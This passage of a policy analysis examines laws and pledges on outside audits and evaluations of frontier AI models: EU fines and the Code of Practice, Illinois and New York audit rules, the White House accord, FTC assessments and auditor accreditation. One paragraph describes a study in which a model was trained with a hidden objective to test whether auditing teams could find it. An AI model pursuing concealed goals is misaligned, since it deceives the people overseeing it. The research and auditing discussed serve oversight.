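The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The implementing regulation then gives the developer at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The trial in the pathogen example took eight weeks, so a developer that has no such trial on file when the findings arrive will have to answer without one unless the Commission extends the deadline.

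The procedure also creates work for experts on the developer's side. Because some of the Commission's file may contain other companies' secrets, normally only a limited number of named outsiders, including lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer, can see it without redactions. None of them may be the developer's employees, so the developer needs outside experts who can read a contested evaluation and judge whether the Commission's testers did it properly. A contract for this work counts against a firm when the Commission next looks for an expert.

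ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a developer for breaking the Act's main rules, but also for ignoring a request, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. A lawyer quoted by Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, stressed that obstruction is punishable on its own. A developer could therefore have a perfectly safe model and still pay for blocking the evaluation that would have shown it.

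The Commission has remedies other than fines. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman warned in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". In an urgent case with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on an initial finding that the developer broke the law. American officials have no such power under the June order.

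A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding, and the Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks them. A promise of quarterly retesting by an outside evaluator would suit this procedure well because officials could easily check it, though the rules do not require such a promise.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if the case goes to court. A developer may have to explain in 2036 why it thought a model was safe in 2026. By then the staff who tested the model will probably have left, and the company may have retired it.

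### The Code of Practice on external evaluators

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, following the Code gives developers more legal certainty than using their own method, but it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

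The Code comes closer than the Act to requiring third-party evaluation. Signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow security and confidentiality rules. They should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, and a developer with no external results must explain why. The Code also recommends regular outside security reviews.

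The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free of the developer's control in reaching conclusions. A small evaluator that earns half its income from one developer would struggle to meet this definition.

The first of two exceptions covers a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model whose risks the developer has good reason to think acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must not score higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, except for minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and it must have no other known difference that would materially raise it. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify,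 but a new flagship that outperforms its predecessor should not.

The second exception is for a developer that makes reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and fails. It is harder to police because nobody has settled what "qualified" means. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, to help the AI Office develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. Until those requirements exist, the developer makes the first judgement about whether a candidate is qualified. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, wrote in *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. This is probably true, but a developer would also need to make this argument to use the exception.

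Strict independence rules make the problem worse in the short run. They reduce the number of evaluators a developer can hire, by excluding those that fail the test for financial dependence, and a developer that finds no evaluator is excused from hiring one. The main restraint is that the AI Office can ask for details of the search, including when it started, what fee and access the developer offered, and who applied. An evaluator that had offered to do the work in good time and received no reply could contradict the developer's claim that it found nobody.

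Even so, the Code should produce better records than the Act alone. Signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Ten years is also the usual maximum period for imposing a fine.

### California and New York

Two American states have disclosure laws for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, assess that risk and report critical safety incidents. Each state's attorney general enforces its law.

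Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, though Illinois will from 2028. According to *AI Audits*, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement on 2 September 2025. A draft of the New York bill would have required an annual audit with a certification signed by the lead auditor, but this was also removed.

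The RAISE Act's only remaining requirement on third-party assessment is that a developer describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its safeguards. California has a similar provision. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, objects that a developer can meet this requirement equally well with rigorous evaluators or with "cursory tick-box consultants". The law does not specify who may assess, what an assessment involves or whether regulators see the result. A developer violates the law if it departs from its own framework, and Schwab argues that this rewards companies for promising little. That incentive is real, but the frameworks are public, so journalists, customers and legislators can compare a vague one with a rival's.

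These laws do create enforceable claims. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an attorney general could bring a case over a company's claim that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. The case would be hard to prove because the state would have to find out what the company's tests showed at the time, using the company's own documents and perhaps a whistleblower. *AI Audits* argues that regulators without recurring audits have to reconstruct events afterwards from weak evidence. The memo draws on other industries and concedes that nobody can be sure how audits would affect AI, but its reasoning is sound, because a signed report from an outsider who was there at the time is better evidence than a reconstruction two years later.

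The penalties give developers little reason to buy such a report. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in under half an hour. The incident reports and published frameworks may matter more in private lawsuits, where a plaintiff could quote them and damages have no such cap.

### The FTC and assessors who stay for years

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American agency most likely to impose an outside assessor on an AI developer, because it has imposed them on technology companies for well over a decade. It enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that long predates AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted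 documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

A deception case depends on whether a company's public statements matched its conduct, so the FTC does not have to prove that a model is dangerous. If a developer advertised that independent experts had tested its safeguards, the agency could ask who the experts were, which version of the model they tested and what they found.

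Most such cases end in a settlement, and the FTC's privacy settlements show what one might contain. Its 2011 order against Google and its 2012 order against Facebook each required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. The company hires and pays the assessor, and the report goes to the agency. One settlement can create about ten assessments. The company has a strong reason to take them seriously, because breaking an FTC order can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, while a first deception usually brings none.

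Facebook's case also shows how such an assessment can fail. The accounting firm PwC assessed the company's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. During that period Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. The number affected later turned out to be in the tens of millions. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order, which lets the agency approve or remove the assessor. The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers say.

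An order against an AI developer would need the stricter terms and a faster schedule. If assessments took place every two years, a developer that releases a model every three months would release eight models from one assessment to the next. An assessor could reasonably review the company's general controls every two years, but would have to check the safeguards at each major release.

### Proof for the agency and a record for the developer

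An agency and a developer may want an outside evaluation of the same model for different reasons. The agency wants to choose the question and to have proof that will survive a challenge. It needs an expert the developer does not pay and a method another laboratory can repeat. In the pathogen case, it would want to know whether the model now on sale helps novices.

To defend itself, the developer has to show that it took reasonable care at release, given what it knew then. A dated report from February that includes the trial plan, the version tested and the developer's response to each finding does this, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous. Even a very good new test in October would not show this. Most of the developer's demand for evaluation should therefore come before any case begins, and most of the agency's after. The developer also has far more money to spend than the agency.

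As with tests before release, an honest audit report can become evidence against the developer. Cooley, which sells legal advice to the companies concerned, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing unresolved risks and gaps between policy and practice. The same article says that audits can reduce the risk of regulatory inquiries. But the risk from disclosure is real. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on its data breach, although the firm had done the work under the direction of the bank's lawyers.

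Lawyers can try harder to keep a report confidential, and Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in audits. But a privileged report has limited use as proof of care, because a developer that shows it to a regulator will probably lose the privilege.

Some invented figures indicate when a developer would rather not know. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model's safeguards have a serious flaw. An outside evaluation costs €1 million and would certainly find it. If the flaw stays in place, there is a 10% chance that the AI Office discovers it. The fine is then €100 million if the developer never looked, and €400 million if it had a report describing the flaw and did nothing. Repairing the flaw removes the risk of a fine. The developer's expected costs are:

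| Choice | Repair costs €5 million | Repair costs €50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Do not evaluate | €3 million | €3 million |
| Evaluate and repair any flaw | €2.5 million | €16 million |
| Evaluate and ignore any flaw | €13 million | €13 million |

For a developer that considers only its own fines, the evaluation is worth buying if repairs would cost less than about €6.7 million. If they would cost more, as when a repair would delay a launch, the developer saves money by skipping the evaluation. Fear of creating evidence therefore most reduces demand for evaluations that would find flaws that are expensive to fix, which are often the flaws the public would most want found.

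Regulators can move that point by penalizing developers for not evaluating their models. If the fine for this were €300 million, not evaluating would cost €9 million on average, and the developer would gain from an evaluation as long as the repair cost less than about €27 million. The AI Office's questions about external evaluation are a step in this direction, because a developer that avoided outside testing now has to tell the regulator.

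## Laws and pledges that require an outside auditor

A developer that doesn't want to find an expensive flaw can choose not to look for one, unless a law requires it to hire an outside auditor. Illinois is the only American state with such a law for frontier models, and its audits start in 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor sooner. Legislators in New York and Congress have proposed further requirements, but none has become law.

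| Scheme and status | Who must buy | What the outsider checks | How often | Who reads the report | If the developer does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the main safety duties, and internal controls | Yearly | The public and state officials, with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
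| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Whether internal controls work | No set interval | A committee of the company's board | No penalty |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model's systemic risks | Each model, with two exceptions | The AI Office | The developer must explain itself to the AI Office |
| New York S10373 and A11636 (bills) | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework, its redactions and its public statements | Yearly | The public gets a summary, and officials can inspect the full report | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
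| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers above the same thresholds as in Illinois | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | Twice a year | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask | The auditor can refer violations to attorneys general |

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, so some models will be subject to the EU's duties but not to an Illinois audit. A developer does not need an office in Illinois to be covered, because the Act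 sets no minimum level of activity in the state, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

A developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the main safety duties. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

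The auditor need not check compliance with the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, because they are in other sections. Cooley describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, which is therefore a little too broad.

A developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. If the developer has promised a trial with volunteers in its framework, the auditor checks that the trial took place and that the developer published a summary of the results. The auditor also has to consider whether the claim was materially false, because section 10 includes the ban on false statements. But the Act does not require the auditor to run a trial, test the model or judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer that promises only an easy quiz, runs it and reports the score has probably complied.

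The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. No state body approves auditors in advance, so in practice the developer decides who is competent. The attorney general can object only afterwards.

Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a consulting contract worth more than the audit might not. The Act also does not expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design. The auditor must disclose how it manages conflicts and which ones its staff have, so readers can at least discount its opinion accordingly.

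The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The access clause does not mention the model itself, so an auditor who wants to run tests may have to argue that they are necessary. The developer may also impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, take no notes and keep no copies.

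Those restrictions protect secrets from thieves and rivals, but they weaken the audit as evidence. Auditors in other fields keep working papers so that they can show later how they reached an opinion. An auditor that took no records away could struggle to explain in 2031 why it signed off in 2028.

### What the Illinois auditor delivers

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10
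- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them enough power
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the methods used and the kinds of information examined
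- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful item, because it covers the people who run the system as well as the documents. The first item is vaguer than it looks, because "substantially" leaves the auditor a lot of discretion and there is no established body of frontier AI audits to limit it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses what to redact, but each redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

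It is unclear whether Illinois officials can see the unredacted report. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to read it, but the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. An attorney general with an open case could presumably demand one. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

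The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report. The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the 30 days for publication start when the report arrives. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will need to wait for some months of conduct to examine. The public may not see a report until late 2028 or even 2029.

A developer that fails to get the required audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. At the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for each specialist, three specialists would cost $1.2 million a year, more than the largest first fine. The fine alone therefore gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit, although few companies of this size would want to ignore the law openly.

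An unfavourable opinion does not by itself lead to a fine. But a developer that breaks its own framework commits a separate violation, so a signed list of deviations could give the attorney general much of the evidence for a case. Only the attorney general can bring that case, because the Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The government's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

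The accord describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that its models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
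4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Large companies already use a similar arrangement for their accounts, with an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The design is sensible because an auditor who finds something alarming can bypass the managers who built the model and tell the directors. But none of the accord's four layers provides for publication, whereas shareholders can read the outside auditor's opinion on a listed company's accounts.

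The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan reports the deadlines that the White House published that evening:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

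A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any internal standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could spend January planning, or could press for stricter standards while the company is still writing them, but if it helped write them it would later be auditing its own work. Because there is no deadline for finishing the audit, a company could also keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and giving the auditor little to do for a year.

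None of the six companies appears to have named its auditor by early December. Anthropic might argue that it already has one, since it gives the evaluation nonprofit METR extensive access and the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". But the wording of the December deadline covers only an auditor, and in its published work on Anthropic, METR has reviewed risk more than internal controls.

A company that misses the dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

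The FTC could still bring a deception case against a signatory that publicly exaggerated its audit. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. A company that says nothing publicly about its audit avoids this risk, which is another reason to expect few published reports.

The accord's most obvious gap is that it defines neither qualification nor independence, as Desai, Schellman's chief executive, pointed out in November. She warned that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. In one of her examples, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the auditor's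 quality. Her audit firm could probably meet such rules more easily than a small research group could. In Federal News Network, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN openly made a commercial argument for rules, saying that they are needed partly to protect careful auditors from being undercut.

Their interest does not make the objection wrong. An auditor who charges for three months of work will lose a contract to one who charges for three weeks if both reports satisfy the White House equally well. But a rule that required only accreditation would favour established audit firms and could exclude the people most likely to notice that a safeguard does not work.

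### New York's bills

New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before it passed. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's S10373 (2026) on 15 May to restore one, and the New York State Assembly's A11636 (2026) followed on 29 July with the same text. The bills would require each large developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year to report on whether the developer had followed its own framework.

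The verifier would have three other jobs that Illinois does not spell out. It would identify where the framework is too unclear to check compliance, judge whether the developer's redactions were legitimate, and say whether the developer's statements to the public or officials conflict with what the verifier found. The first job partly answers Schwab's complaint that the RAISE Act rewards companies for promising little. A verifier could not make a developer write a stricter framework, but it could say publicly that a vague one was impossible to audit.

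New York would also give the developer less control over the result. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, and the developer would have to link to it. The attorney general and the state office that administers the law could inspect the unredacted report on request, whereas Illinois left open whether officials could see it.

Until 2029, developers would be able to choose any verifier, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, they could use only state-accredited verifiers, under rules due by 1 July 2028. That would leave six months for firms to apply and officials to assess them, which looks tight for a field with no established auditors. If neither bill passes this month, the sponsors will have to start again, because New York's two-year legislative term expires at the end of 2026.

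### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June that would go further than either state. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a large developer to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by CAISI, within a year of enactment and twice a year after that.

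The IVO would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer follows its framework. The draft calls safeguards adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The developer with the easy quiz could therefore pass an audit in Illinois but fail one under this draft.

This test is weaker than it sounds. The model in the earlier example has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, an expected loss of $100 million. If its anticipated benefits were worth $5 billion, they would outweigh the risk fifty times over, and the IVO would have to accept the model even if the developer had refused to buy the $50 million safeguard that would have removed the risk completely. A better test would be whether any further safeguard was worth its cost.

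The access rules are stronger than in Illinois. The IVO could demand records, systems and conversations with staff, and its report would have to describe any material limit the developer placed on its work. It would also continue monitoring between audits. If the IVO concluded that a model's new ability had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and would have to attach the IVO's signed opinion on whether the response was good enough. CAISI could order extra audits after an incident or a major change to a model.

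The public would see less than in Illinois. The reports would go to CAISI and to state attorneys general who opted in, and would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Officials could act on a bad report that customers and journalists might never know existed.

Under the draft, the safety duties that an IVO would check would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, as would the provision establishing CAISI. The first audit could come a year after enactment, so each developer might need only four or five in total. An auditing firm would have to recover the cost of its licence and staff from those audits, or bet on renewal.

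The draft includes a section headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", which suggests that federal rules would replace at least some of Illinois's requirements. Trahan's later bill, the revised FRONTIER Act, would not override stronger state laws, so developers would still need their Illinois audits if it passed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill keeps a federal role in evaluation and would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

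Virginia has been more cautious. A new state law directs officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible and what effect it would have, according to DLA Piper.

### How much work this would create

A simple formula gives the number of engagements a year:

engagements = (developers × audits per developer) + (model releases × outside evaluations per release)

Nobody has published an official count of the developers these laws would cover, so the inputs are guesses. The low case assumes five developers, roughly the Institute for Security and Technology's count of frontier laboratories, each with two major releases a year. Illinois requires one audit per developer, and the EU's Code of Practice leads to one outside evaluation per release. The high case assumes twelve developers, to allow for Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and some Chinese companies, each with four releases a year.

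The high case assumes that every proposal also takes effect. Illinois and New York would each require one audit a year and the federal government would require two, so a developer would face up to four a year. The United States, the EU and Australia would each require an outside evaluation of every release, though independent evaluations are only proposed in Australia. If the governments accepted one another's reports, two audits a year and one evaluation per release would satisfy all of them.

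- Low case: 5 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 15 engagements
- High case, reports accepted everywhere: 12 × 2 + 48 × 1 = 72 engagements
- High case, no reports accepted elsewhere: 12 × 4 + 48 × 3 = 192 engagements

Mutual acceptance would remove 120 of the 192 engagements, or more than 60%. Of those 120, 96 are evaluations and 24 are audits, because there are more releases than developers. For a firm that specialises in testing models, an agreement between the US federal government, the EU and Australia to share test results would matter much more than any agreement between Illinois and New York.

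If an evaluation takes eight specialists one month, as in the earlier CAISI example, and an audit takes five people four months, the engagements in the low case would need about 15 full-time specialists, or $6 million a year at $400,000 each. The high case would need 72 with mutual acceptance and 176 without, or about $29 million and $70 million a year. A single small firm could do all the work in the low case. Even the largest figure is tiny next to what the developers spend on computing, so cost is a poor argument against checking.

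Illinois's emergency management agency can let a developer comply with the state's Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if the federal text requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it requires nothing. The Act has no similar provision for reports from other states or the EU. In the high case, accepting federal audits in Illinois would remove only 12 engagements.

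The gap between 72 and 192 probably overstates the extra work, because one team can often write two reports. An auditor who has read a developer's files for Illinois already has most of the information New York would ask for, and could add the sections on redactions and vague promises in a few weeks. Evaluations are harder to combine if each government insists on keeping its tests secret. Some duplication is also worth paying for, because if every government relied on one evaluation, they would all miss any flaw in the safeguards that the evaluator missed.

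These figures exclude the accord, which adds as many as six audits with no set schedule, and laws that reach beyond frontier developers. Cooley cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and Vietnam's AI law, which requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment. This work could keep an audit firm busy between jobs for frontier developers.

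From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with Illinois before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, and the state must publish a list of developers that have filed. Auditors will then have the names of their likely customers a year before the first audits are due.

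## Who may audit: registration, licensing and the lack of named suppliers

No government publishes a list of organisations qualified to audit AI developers, although Illinois will list the developers that need an auditor. The six companies in the White House accord must choose auditors by 31 December 2026 without an official list to choose from. Buyers in older industries rarely have this problem, because public bodies decided long ago who may carry out each kind of test.

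### How a mature field names its testers

Electrical safety in American workplaces shows how the process normally works. Federal rules require an approved laboratory to certify many kinds of equipment before employees may use them. A laboratory becomes approved, and stays approved, in six steps:

1. Experts publish a standard. For a power drill, it describes each test, such as measuring how much current leaks into the casing, and sets a pass mark.
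2. The laboratory shows that it is competent, for example by testing a sample whose properties the examiner already knows.
3. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory and confirms that it is competent and impartial for those particular tests.
4. The government designates the laboratory. Here the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lists the standards to which each laboratory may test.
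5. The agency supervises the laboratory through regular audits.
6. If the laboratory's work deteriorates, the agency can remove it from the list.

OSHA does most of the third step itself, while many other schemes leave it to separate accreditation bodies. Either way, the later steps depend on the earlier ones, because an accreditor cannot confirm that a laboratory performs a test properly if nobody has agreed on the test.

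For frontier models, only fragments of this sequence exist:

| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, but there are no agreed tests or pass marks for catastrophic risk |
| Competence test | None that a government recognises |
| Accreditation | Available to firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Designation | California must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 |
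| Supervision | California will require annual reports from the organisations it designates |
| Removal | California must write procedures by 1 January 2028, and can strike auditors from a registry from 2029 |

The competence test may be the easiest missing step to add, because an examiner can plant flaws in a model and measure whether each candidate evaluator finds them, without first deciding how safe a model must be. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, so the results depended on access as well as skill.

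A test needs quite a few planted flaws to distinguish strong firms from weak ones. Suppose a strong firm finds 90% of planted flaws, a weak firm finds 50%, and each discovery is independent of the others. If the examiner plants five flaws and requires a firm to find at least four, the strong firm passes 92% of the time and the weak one 19%. With ten flaws and a pass mark of eight, the figures are 93% and 5%. The test still wouldn't show whether a firm can find unfamiliar kinds of flaw, since examiners can plant only the kinds they already know about.

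### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. A certification body can audit a company against the standard and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for those bodies, including what their auditors must know and how much time an audit should take.

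Companies can therefore already buy accredited certificates. Anthropic received one in January 2025 from Schellman, Desai's firm, which an American accreditation body had approved to issue them.

Neither standard limits how dangerous a model may be or prescribes a test for measuring the danger. If a certified developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, the certification auditor checks that the developer has a process for assessing such risks, follows it and corrects its mistakes. The auditor does not run a trial with volunteers to test the claim. A developer could therefore keep its certificate while selling a model that can teach virology well, as long as its process had identified the risk and the responsible manager had accepted it. The developer also chooses which parts of its organisation the certificate covers, and these may not include the research division.

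Accreditation against these standards is therefore better evidence that a firm can do the Illinois audit of internal controls than that it can get past a model's safeguards.

### Why the EU's notified bodies do not fill the gap

The EU has a long-established way to name testers. A member state assesses a testing organisation and, if satisfied, notifies the European Commission, which is why these organisations are called "notified bodies". They already check products such as medical devices and lifts, and the AI Act gives them a role in checking some high-risk AI systems.

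Notified bodies assess only some of the AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. When AI is a safety component of a product that already needs a notified body, the same body examines the AI as part of the product. Among the Act's other high-risk uses, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and even then a provider can usually avoid one by following official standards in full. Providers of AI for hiring or credit scoring assess their own systems.

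A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models. The AI Office enforces that chapter, and notified bodies have no role in it. If a manufacturer builds a diagnostic device on a frontier model, a notified body may examine whether the device diagnoses patients safely, but it will not examine whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen.

Extending the notified bodies' remit would not solve the problem quickly, because most of their experience is in product safety. The European think tank interface has instead urged the AI Office to oversee a network of independent evaluators under a clear accreditation scheme, and wants the office and member states to support the market with grants and competitions. The scheme would help close the Code of Practice's exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, because developers could no longer decide who was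 qualified.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards" without a standard

Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, and those rules cannot apply literally to a biology test of an AI model.

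The nearest usable rules are the accounting profession's attestation standards, such as those of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They allow an accountant to report on almost any subject if the criteria for judging it are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. The standards cover how the accountant works, including independence, planning, evidence and records, but they don't define what makes a model safe.

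An Illinois auditor can follow an established method, but must take the criteria from the Act and the developer's own framework. A promise to run "an eight-week trial with volunteers before each major release" works well as a criterion. But two competent auditors could look at the same records and disagree about whether a developer had kept a promise of "rigorous biological testing", so a careful auditor would report that this promise was too vague to audit.

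Accountants also distinguish between two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the company complied. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing suggested otherwise. Illinois does not require a report to state its level of assurance. Readers who don't study the methods section could therefore find two reports equally reassuring even though one auditor did far less work.

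The phrase "best practices" is broad enough to include the methods of technical evaluators. If the attorney general challenged an audit, a court would probably consider what careful auditors were doing at the time. With perhaps five developers to audit in the first year, most of that evidence will come from the work of a handful of firms. By choosing those firms, developers will also influence what becomes "generally accepted".

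### California's designation law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements", which is misleading because SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, and AB 1405 regulates auditors without requiring anyone to use one.

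SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs). The nonprofit Fathom, the main advocate of IVOs, sponsored the bill. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which a government sets safety outcomes, licensed private organisations compete to verify them, and developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and "the legal clarity that comes with it". Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including frontier developers.

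The law that passed contains much less than that. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive texts of the bill, which began as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep client records. An early AI version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models for renewable three-year terms. A certificate would have been a defence against lawsuits over injuries, but a later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write two tiers of safety standards.

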